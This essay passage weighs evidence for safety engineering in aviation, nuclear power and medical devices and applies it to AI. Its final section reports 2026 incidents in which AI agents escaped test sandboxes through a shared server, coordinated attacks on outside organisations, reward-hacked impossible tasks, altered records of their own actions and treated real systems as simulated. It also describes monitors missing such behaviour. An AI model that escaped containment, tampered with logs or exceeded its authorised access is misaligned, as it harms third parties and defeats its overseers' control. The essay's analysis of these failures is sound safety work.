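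The estimate is too low if the teams tend to notice the same hazards, which is likely when they have had the same training. Two teams of AI researchers might agree on nearly every hazard and conclude that almost none remained, even though neither had considered the night shift. Pairing a team of safety engineers with a team of AI researchers would reduce this problem. If their lists were nearly the same, that would also be good evidence that the field loses little by having few safety engineers.

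Five teams in each group would produce 20 analyses. If one person did each, and each took 10 to 12 hours as the image-generator analyses did, the total would be only 200 to 240 hours. Gathering the information and judging the results would each take longer. The larger obstacles are persuading an AI company to open a real product to 20 teams and finding enough safety engineers for ten of them.

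## Industry experience: the record of aviation, nuclear power and medical devices

Without a controlled trial, the best evidence about safety engineering is the record of industries that have had to practise it for decades. Commercial aviation has the best figures, which show an enormous improvement. It is much harder to tell how much of that improvement came from hazard analysis, because manufacturers, airlines and regulators changed many other things over the same years.

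### Fifty years of safer flying

Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra measure a passenger's chance of dying each time they board a flight. MIT News' *Study* gives their worldwide figures:

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

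The risk to passengers fell by about 7 per cent a year, halving every decade, and was about 39 times lower at the end than at the start.

Other counts show the same trend but differ in detail. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021 to 2025. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives about one per 11 million flights (0.09 per million) for 2025, but counts only larger jets, not turboprops. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares the last two decades and finds that the fatal accident rate fell by 60 per cent while departures rose by 22 per cent. Neither manufacturer counted the Air India 787 that crashed in June 2025 and killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet settled the cause. Including it would have raised Airbus's total for the year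 from three fatal accidents to four.

### Sharing out the credit

Airbus attributes the improvement to regulation, training, safety culture and technology, and its evidence is most detailed for technology. Airbus sorts jets into four generations. Over the ten years to 2025, third-generation aircraft, which introduced electronic cockpit displays, had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights. Fourth-generation aircraft, whose computers stop a pilot from exceeding the limits of safe flight, had 0.04. Both figures cover the same years, so better airports and air traffic control cannot explain the whole gap.

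Airbus has an interest in the comparison, because it built the aircraft that made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It also places Boeing's 737 MAX in the third generation, although that aircraft entered service in 2017. The lower rate is based on very few accidents. Even in 2025 there were only about 21 million fourth-generation flights, so a rate of 0.04 per million implies no more than about eight fatal accidents in the whole decade.

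The types of accident that became rarer are better evidence, because they match the purpose of the new equipment. Between the second and third generations, the rate of fatal crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87 per cent. The third generation had navigation displays and an alarm that warns of nearby terrain. Between the third and fourth, fatal accidents from loss of control fell by 91 per cent. An engineer would predict roughly this pattern from the controls added. Engineers rank alarms low among safety controls, but the terrain alarm seems to have helped a great deal.

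These controls may have come more from accidents than from hazard analysis. American regulators first required ground-proximity alarms after an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia in 1974, and required better ones after another crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes how manufacturers designing a new aircraft study the incidents, accidents and maintenance troubles of earlier models. Hazard analysts need to know what can go wrong, and in aviation much of that knowledge came from crashes. Learning from accidents in this way is a more disciplined version of fly–fix–fly, and it worked because each accident was limited to one flight.

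Differences between countries suggest that airline safety depends on more than design. Barnett and Reig Torra divide countries into three groups by safety record, and in 2018–2022 passengers in the worst group were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the best. Airlines in all three groups buy most of their jets from the same few manufacturers, so the hazard analysis done at the design stage is largely the same. Some of the gap may come from older aircraft and more difficult airports, and the rest presumably comes from maintenance, training and supervision.

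Barnett suggests that collision-avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of American regulators and accident investigators all helped, but his paper did not set out to explain the trend. LSE's *Why flying is safer than ever* (2018) credits "insight rather than oversight", meaning that the industry taught people to speak up and learn from errors, and warns that strict, punitive policies would probably backfire. The two explanations overlap, because crews report their mistakes partly because aviation's rules protect people who do, and accident investigators with legal powers provide both oversight and insight.

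Testing cannot explain aviation's safety record, because nobody can test an airliner for long enough to demonstrate such low failure rates. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that this should make the reliability jetliners have achieved impossible. Part of the explanation is probably that designs change slowly and airlines fly them a great deal. Airlines made about 35 million jet flights in 2025, many of them in descendants of the A320, which entered service in 1988. No frontier AI model stays in service for nearly that long.

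### Reactors and radiation machines

Nuclear power has far less operating experience, and its record is a harsher test of the engineers' calculations. Operators have run commercial reactors for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely damaged the cores of five reactors. That is about one in 4,000 reactor-years. The American regulator's goal is less than one in 10,000, but that goal covers only American reactors, and only one of the five was American. Fukushima is a good example of a common-cause failure, because a single tsunami flooded nearly all of the site's many emergency generators.

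Nobody counts how often hospitals use each medical device, so there is no equivalent of an accident rate per flight, and the evidence consists mostly of cases. The best known is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients between 1985 and 1987, several of whom died. The manufacturer's hazard analysis, a fault tree, left out programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. An earlier model had one of the same software faults, but its mechanical interlocks had blocked the beam. The manufacturer replaced those interlocks with software in the Therac-25.

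The Therac-25 accidents support safety engineers' advice to use independent barriers, but they also count against the engineers' record. Keeping the old interlocks, which were crude but shared nothing with the software, would have prevented several of the overdoses. The formal analysis gave false reassurance about the software, which later injured patients.

### The Nimrod's safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably reached a hot-air duct. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005 to find this kind of danger.

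The Nimrod Review (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) quotes his description of it as "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified" when it presented the work as finished. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. A team that already believes this will treat the safety case as a description of a safe aircraft, and will have little reason to inspect the fuel pipes closely.

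Safety engineers disagree about what to learn from the loss of the Nimrod. Leveson told a US Senate committee in *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* (2011) that the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss. But Haddon-Cave, the report's author, also wrote that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill, care and attention. Leveson doubts that the method can be relied on to produce a good safety case.

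### Leveson's case against safety cases

Leveson's main reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Suppose an engineer writing a safety case finds ten test reports that support it and one odd reading from a temperature sensor. The engineer needs the ten reports for the argument, and the odd reading only makes the document harder to finish. Leveson also thinks the regulator who reads the argument tends to adopt the author's way of thinking.

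Leveson (2011) also wrote in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates than others. Wilkinson called this a "bold statement" in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. It is a weak argument against safety cases because drilling for oil at sea is dangerous with or without them, and British industries tended to adopt them after a disaster. According to Habli and colleagues, the nuclear industry did so in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire, the offshore industry after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the builders of high-rise housing after 72 people died at Grenfell Tower. Higher accident rates in these industries may therefore reflect the dangers that led them to adopt safety cases.

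The point about bias is stronger, but other engineers have challenged it too. In the System Safety Mailing List thread *NYTimes* (2014), Peter Ladkin asked why the problem did not afflict civil aviation "in spades". American aircraft manufacturers have long used their own employees to approve designs on the regulator's behalf, and those employees ought to be at least as biased as the author of a safety case. Yet airliners were extremely safe. This was a good question in 2014, but the 737 MAX crashes have since weakened the argument behind it.

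Hawkins, who teaches at York and accepts much of Leveson's diagnosis, wants to change how engineers write safety cases. After adding each level of the argument, they would look for reasons it might be false and deal with them before continuing. An independent reviewer would then check the case, and the team would update it while the system is in use. His example is an insulin pump whose top claim is that it is adequately safe for routine use, and he insists that writing the claim down does not mean assuming it. The method seems sensible, and it would have forced somebody to confront the Nimrod's open hazards. But one simplified example cannot show that it reduces bias among tired engineers with a deadline.

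### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. In both crashes a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS pushed it down repeatedly until the crew lost control.

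Boeing's engineers had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. They graded this as "major" in normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic", because they assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. That grade allowed them to depend on a single sensor. American accident investigators later found that Boeing had not tested the assumption about pilots with the several other cockpit alarms that a broken sensor sets off at the same time. Boeing also made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and some of the officials who certified the aircraft did not know about the change.

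The engineers had therefore listed the hazard, but their analysis failed at the next step, when they graded it. Many plans for controlling AI agents also rely on a person to notice trouble and step in, and a hazard analysis that assumes this person will do so competently could fail in the same way. Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf. Ladkin had asked about this arrangement, and congressional investigators criticised it after the crashes.

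The MAX also shows that newer aircraft are not always safer. According to Boeing, it has had 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures, against 0.08 for the 737 models it replaced. Two accidents are too few to conclude much about the aircraft since Boeing corrected it, but they led to the whole fleet being grounded for 20 months.

Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, repeat Leveson's argument that accidents like these, in which the software meets its requirements, are now the usual kind. They quote the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who admitted in 1996 that he and other advocates of formal proof had expected programmers to embrace it, and that he had found failures nearly always came from poor analysis of requirements or poor management. His experience may be relevant to AI safety researchers who hope to prove properties of neural networks.

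### Thin evidence for the methods themselves

The Nimrod and the MAX show that a safety analysis can fail, but some safety researchers doubt that anyone has established whether such analyses usually help. Martelaro and colleagues report that Andrew Rae and colleagues (2020) questioned the usefulness of some hazard analysis methods because little is known about whether and how practitioners use them. Interviews by Martelaro and colleagues suggested that regulation is the main reason for the work. If so, an engineer may fill in a failure table after the design is settled, when the table is unlikely to change it.

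Safety cases have the same weakness, as their supporters at York concede. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that the main review of the subject relied on published literature and interviewees' accounts of their own work. They add that most safety activities raise the same question about evidence, and that an engineering team is very unlikely to build a system twice so that researchers can compare two methods.

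Accident figures do not help much either, because accidents are rare. Boeing counted 31 fatal accidents worldwide between 2016 and 2025. If accidents occur at random, such a count typically varies by about 5.6 either way (√31) even when the underlying risk stays the same. A new form of hazard analysis that prevented a fifth of these accidents could have saved hundreds of lives, but it would have lowered the count by only about six, which could not be confidently distinguished from chance.

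AI researchers who ask for proof that hazard analysis works are asking for something that aviation does not have. Safety engineers can cite aviation's record in support of hazard analysis combined with investigation, regulation, training and careful design, but they cannot say what hazard analysis would achieve alone.

### Why aviation's software rules do not fit a neural network

Under DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, engineers working on the most critical software break the requirements for the whole system down into detailed requirements, then write code to meet each one. They must be able to trace every requirement to the code and tests that fulfil it, and every line of code back to a requirement. A line with no requirement is a warning sign because it might do something nobody asked for.

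Engineers then measure how much of the code the tests ran. At the highest level, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. If some code never runs in a test, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

A small neural network with 100 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output has 20,301 adjustable numbers: 20,100 weights and 201 offsets. The program that runs it needs perhaps 20 lines of code, which multiply, add and repeat. An engineer can easily trace those lines to a requirement and exercise all of them with a handful of inputs. The resulting certificate would provide almost no assurance, because the network's behaviour depends on the 20,301 numbers, which are set by training. Nobody can say which requirement the 7,000th number, for example, fulfils or what its value should be.

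The requirement for the whole network is also hard to write. An airline might want a camera system that recognises a runway, but even pilots, who can all do this, cannot write down which patterns of pixels make up a runway. Developers instead use examples, which serve as the specification although nobody has checked them the way engineers check a specification.

This misfit may matter less than it first appears, because line-by-line tracing is part of verification, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no modern aircraft has crashed because verification failed. Analysts can also look for hazards in a runway detector without tracing anything. But engineers did trace the software that earned this clean record, and it would be rash to assume that the record would survive without the tracing.

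### What the regulators did

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) kept the two-way links but applied them to data instead of code. In a March 2024 concept paper, it set out a process called learning assurance. The applicant defines the conditions in which the system will work, derives requirements for the training data from those conditions, and shows that the data cover them. After training, the applicant tests the model on data it has not seen. In service, the system must detect inputs from outside the defined conditions. EASA covered only systems that assist a person or work alongside one, and excluded those that keep learning in service.

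In its 2024 roadmap for assuring the safety of AI, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly separates "learned" systems, whose training has ended, from "learning" ones, which change during use. It proposes introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low.

A medical device manufacturer may want to retrain its model every year, but a significant change to an approved device normally needs a new review. In 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays. In its application, the company lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining on images from new scanners. It also describes how it will test each new version, sets the score the version must reach, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA approves the plan,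 the company can make those changes without asking again. It must return to the FDA if it wants the software to find tumours as well, because that is a new use.

The two main documents for car makers are ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600. ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification, covers AI components in road vehicles and adds requirements for data and training to the industry's existing safety standards. UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, built around a safety case. Safe Autonomy, a blog on the subject, explains how developers can attach a measurable indicator to each claim in the case. For example, a claim that a car detects pedestrians reliably might come with a limit on how often it brakes late for one. If the cars on the road exceed the limit, the claim is false and the developer has to deal with it. This partly answers Leveson, because data from the road can show that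 a claim is false even after the author of the safety case has stopped looking for errors.

Nuclear regulators have been the most cautious. The British, American and Canadian regulators published joint principles on AI in September 2024 that start from existing nuclear engineering practice. The regulators ask developers to consider how much autonomy an AI system has and how serious a failure would be, and to take more care as either increases.

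| Field | Document | Status | Main limit on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | EASA concept paper (2024) and proposed specifications (November 2025) | Proposal, with comments due by February 2026 | Training ends before service |
| Aviation, US | FAA roadmap (2024) | A plan, not a set of rules | "Learned" systems first |
| Medical devices, US | FDA guidance on change plans (final version December 2024) | In use, with a statute behind it | Listed changes within the same intended use |
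| Cars | ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) | Provisional specification, valid for three years before review | AI components of a vehicle |
| Self-driving vehicles | UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Voluntary standard | Stated operating conditions |
| Nuclear power | Joint principles (September 2024) | Advice from three regulators | Autonomy and consequences of failure |

### A bounded task

These documents are good evidence that safety engineers can cope with learned software. They replaced line-by-line tracing, which had been central to safety practice, with rules about data, tests on unseen cases, and monitoring in service. They kept hazard analysis and the stated operating conditions. Leveson and Thomas would probably say that the hardest part remains, since they list how to assure that an AI component meets its safety requirements as an open research question.

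An AI safety researcher could take the same documents as evidence for the opposite view. In every case the regulators made the problem manageable by limiting the task. The runway detector only detects runways, and it stops learning before it flies. The X-ray software is not allowed to add a new diagnosis on its own. A general-purpose model has no such limits, and its users find new tasks for it every day. If the methods work only on a limited task, the certified industries' experience does not show that they would work on a frontier model as its makers sell it.

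I think both readings are right because they concern different decisions. A hospital or an airline that builds a frontier model into one product can set the limits itself. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the developers of each application must do this because only they know the environment, and that the model's maker should ask which general claims about the model would help them most. Limits on a system's surroundings can also make up for not knowing what happens inside it. Operators of a nuclear plant define a safe range for pressure, temperature, neutron flux and coolant flow, and the protection system shuts the reactor down if it leaves that range, without detailed sensing of the core. Spending limits and a blocked network connection constrain an AI agent in a similar way.

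The older industries offer no precedent for a developer's decision to release a general-purpose model, or to use one inside the company with few restrictions. Their engineers never found a way to certify a machine for every possible use. An applicant who asked EASA to approve such a machine would first have to state its purpose, and EASA could refuse until the applicant did.

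## Case reports: the AI agent incidents of 2026

AI companies did not need a regulator's approval to run general-purpose agents in 2026, and some of those agents got into other organisations' computers. Three of these incidents are the closest thing frontier AI has to an accident record.

The two incidents with published investigations had both ordinary causes and causes in the model itself. Safety engineers would expect the first kind, such as untested barriers, misunderstandings between organisations, and warnings that nobody acted on. Researchers who think frontier AI is a new kind of problem would expect the second kind, in which an agent pursues its task beyond what anyone authorised.

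Three selected cases cannot show how common either kind is. Two of them also come from the same unusual kind of test, in which a developer turns off a model's safeguards and tells it to attack something. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned clients that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern.

### The server that every sandbox shared

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could attack software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet connection. Between 11 and 13 July, agents nevertheless broke into Hugging Face's live systems and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

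The agents needed ordinary software packages to do their work, so OpenAI let the sandboxes fetch them from a shared internal server. The agents used that server to reach both the internet and one another. Some of the flaws they exploited were unknown even to the server's maker, so no hazard analyst could have listed them in advance. But the diagram that an STPA analyst draws at the start would have shown one server between many sandboxes and the outside world. The analyst could then have asked what would happen if that server didn't work as intended, without knowing how it might fail. In response to the incident, OpenAI is putting two independent layers of network isolation around its high-risk sandboxes.

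OpenAI relied on a server to isolate its agents from one another. Outside researchers whom OpenAI brought in from METR and Redwood Research understood that the server's maker had not designed it to hide one user's activity from another's (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The isolation failed, and about 1,200 agents found each other on the server and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

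The number of agents matters as much as the quality of the barrier. Suppose each agent independently had one chance in 1,000 of finding a way out. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent. If the agents can share what they find, one success is enough for all of them. One failure in 1,000 demands would be a respectable rate for an emergency valve in a chemical plant, where demands are rare, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

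### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI had evidence of the problem well before July:

- On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, and tried to get at them through the package server.
- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet when they should not have.
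- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop.
- On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had gained an administrator's control over it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the routes it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet within 47 hours of the rebuilt server coming online. OpenAI had fallen back on fly–fix–fly.

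Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI thinks its present monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but an alert might not have been enough, since staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. On 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages, although responders had described the message board a week earlier.

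A new rule about how to respond to alerts therefore looks more valuable than another alarm. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Like a safety case, the rule puts the burden of proof on the teams running the activity.

The people on call in June did not know which alert would matter, and judging them fairly would require knowing how many false alarms they had dealt with that month. No evidence shows that a safety engineer on the team would have changed the outcome. An engineer with the authority to stop the test might have done so, but one who could only advise would have been in the same position as the engineer at the missile silo.

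### Tasks that nobody could finish

A better barrier would have contained the agents, but it would not explain why they were trying to get out. They were being tested on ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. Its creators had warned that some might be impossible, and 198 remain unsolved by any model in OpenAI's own runs. Those 198 are 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The longer an agent worked on a task, the more likely it was to join these discussions.

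OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning a score without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's training had encouraged this. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded. This kind of probing became more frequent over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

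The two investigations disagree about the agents' goal. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI had apparently never built such a check. In STPA's terms, they were controllers with a wrong process model, like the pharmacist looking at Saturday's blood test. An analyst could have asked what an agent would do if it misjudged the scorer, but would probably have needed a machine-learning researcher to guess the answer.

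Agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, a problem with no counterpart in the older industries. Air accident investigators, for example, do not have to check whether an aircraft has edited its flight recorder. Wijk and colleagues found small successful alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

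OpenAI called the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Safety engineers would find the combination less surprising, since most of the accidents they study require several conditions at once. OpenAI's later experiments support Dobbe's view that safety is a property of the whole system. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software that surround its commercial products. The company describes some of these results as preliminary, and it knew what it was looking for when it ran the experiments.

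### A contractor's open network

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. The company found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet and got into the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incidents at the three organisations affected. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, 15 outside computers ran harmful software that a model had published.

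A contractor, Irregular, had built the test environments. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so no agent had to defeat a barrier. Someone should have checked the network before each test, but neither company did.

Safety engineers closely examine where one organisation's responsibility ends and another's begins, because each side can assume that the other has done the checking. By then, Anthropic had spent months on security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic admitted that this work had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The company had also relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test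 environment. The contractor's network was part of the system, whether or not Anthropic had counted it as such.

The notice about internet access made matters worse because it was false, which gave the model a reason to treat real computers as simulated. Even an accurate notice is a weak control. One fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, which a quick search would have revealed. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable, and write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions.

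In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It revised that judgement in September, reporting that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. The July judgement had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. For the September assessment, researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, whose behaviour worried the researchers most, continued as the signs of a real network became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

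The researchers also tested whether monitors would have caught the incidents. A monitor that blocks actions in real time caught them reliably. Another, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. This was a common-cause failure of the model and its monitor.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. That is probably right, and it is the best evidence in these cases for the engineers' side, since the missing control was a routine check. But on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test where the testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a failed seal was not the cause.

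### How long it took to tell anyone

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The case is useful mainly as a test of detection and reporting, because these dates do not show why the agent opened the files.

Australian aviation law gives the people responsible for an aircraft much less time. Under the Transport Safety Investigation Act 2003, they must report an accident or serious incident as soon as reasonably practicable and send a written report within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when they know about the event, so a fair comparison starts in August, when OpenAI found out. From then, OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days, depending on the exact day it found out. The earlier delay was a failure to detect the incident,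 which is rarer in aviation because a crash is hard to overlook.

Aviation's reporting duty also covers events that hurt nobody. American operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of a flight-control failure or an in-flight fire, and must preserve the recorders and other records. A comparable rule for AI would have covered the events of 26 May and 5 July at OpenAI. On 6 July the company told the package server's maker about a flaw, as is customary in computer security, but there was no similar custom for reporting what the agents had done.

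California's 2025 frontier AI law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Three of the four categories of incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. An agent that broke into a company's systems without injuring anyone might not fit any of these categories.

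One disclosure led to the next. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack four days later. Its announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and the two organisations Anthropic first reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic then found a fourth incident from January while gathering transcripts for METR. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the much wider search that followed, which found no others as serious. This sequence strongly supports compulsory reporting, because OpenAI and Anthropic each found their problem after another company had disclosed one.

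No public body collects such reports the way an accident investigator does. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026), is an AI-written summary that dates the events between April and July, because the January incident was not yet public. In a letter to Anthropic on 2 September, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the company had not released its logs or fully explained its rules for escalating incidents and reporting them to the government (Casar, 2026). He could set a deadline for answers but, unlike a transport investigator, could not demand the records.

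### Sorting the causes

| Incident | Barriers and interfaces | Warnings and reporting | Behaviour of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Sandboxes shared a server that could not keep them apart | Staff saw signs from late May and let tests continue | Agents cheated on their tasks, cooperated and altered records |
| Anthropic's tests | Neither company checked the contractor's network | Nobody noticed for months | Models explained away signs that their targets were real |
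| Medicare files | Unclear | OpenAI learned in August and told the government in September | An agent opened non-public files, for unclear reasons |

A hazard analysis ordinarily looks for what the first two columns contain, but the remedies differ in difficulty. A network check would have protected Anthropic's contractor because the models there used an open connection. OpenAI needed a barrier that could withstand agents searching for weak points in it, so the earlier argument about adversaries applies here.

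The columns also overlap more than the table suggests. The impossible tasks were a defect in the test, and the agents' response to them came from training. Anthropic found evidence of the same link when it deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems more than the version without the extra training did. A safety engineer could reasonably have counted the training exercises as part of the system and treated each flawed one as a hazard, if somebody could explain what models learn from them.

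### Who investigated

OpenAI ran its own investigation of the Hugging Face incident and hired CrowdStrike, a computer security firm, to check key findings. Three AI safety researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. None of these organisations investigates accidents in transport or industry.

The visitors took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except in places they marked. They acknowledged considering that a difficult investigation might discourage other companies from inviting them in. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

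Their remit was narrower than an accident investigator's, mostly covering 7 to 13 July and excluding the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own response and its planned remedies. No independent party therefore reviewed the decision to let the test continue on 27 June. The National Transportation Safety Board examined this kind of decision at Uber after the crash in Tempe. An American aircraft maker may lend its experts to one of the board's investigations, but the board writes the report.

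METR has since called for deeper independent investigations, which it expects could take weeks or months. According to The Decoder, these would examine which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded or deceived people, which training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. An accident investigator would also want to know who received each warning, what authority that person had, and what would have been lost by stopping.

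Anthropic's agreement with METR leaves more room for such questions. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and allows employees to share confidential information. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic dealt with how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the investigation of the hacking incidents is separate.
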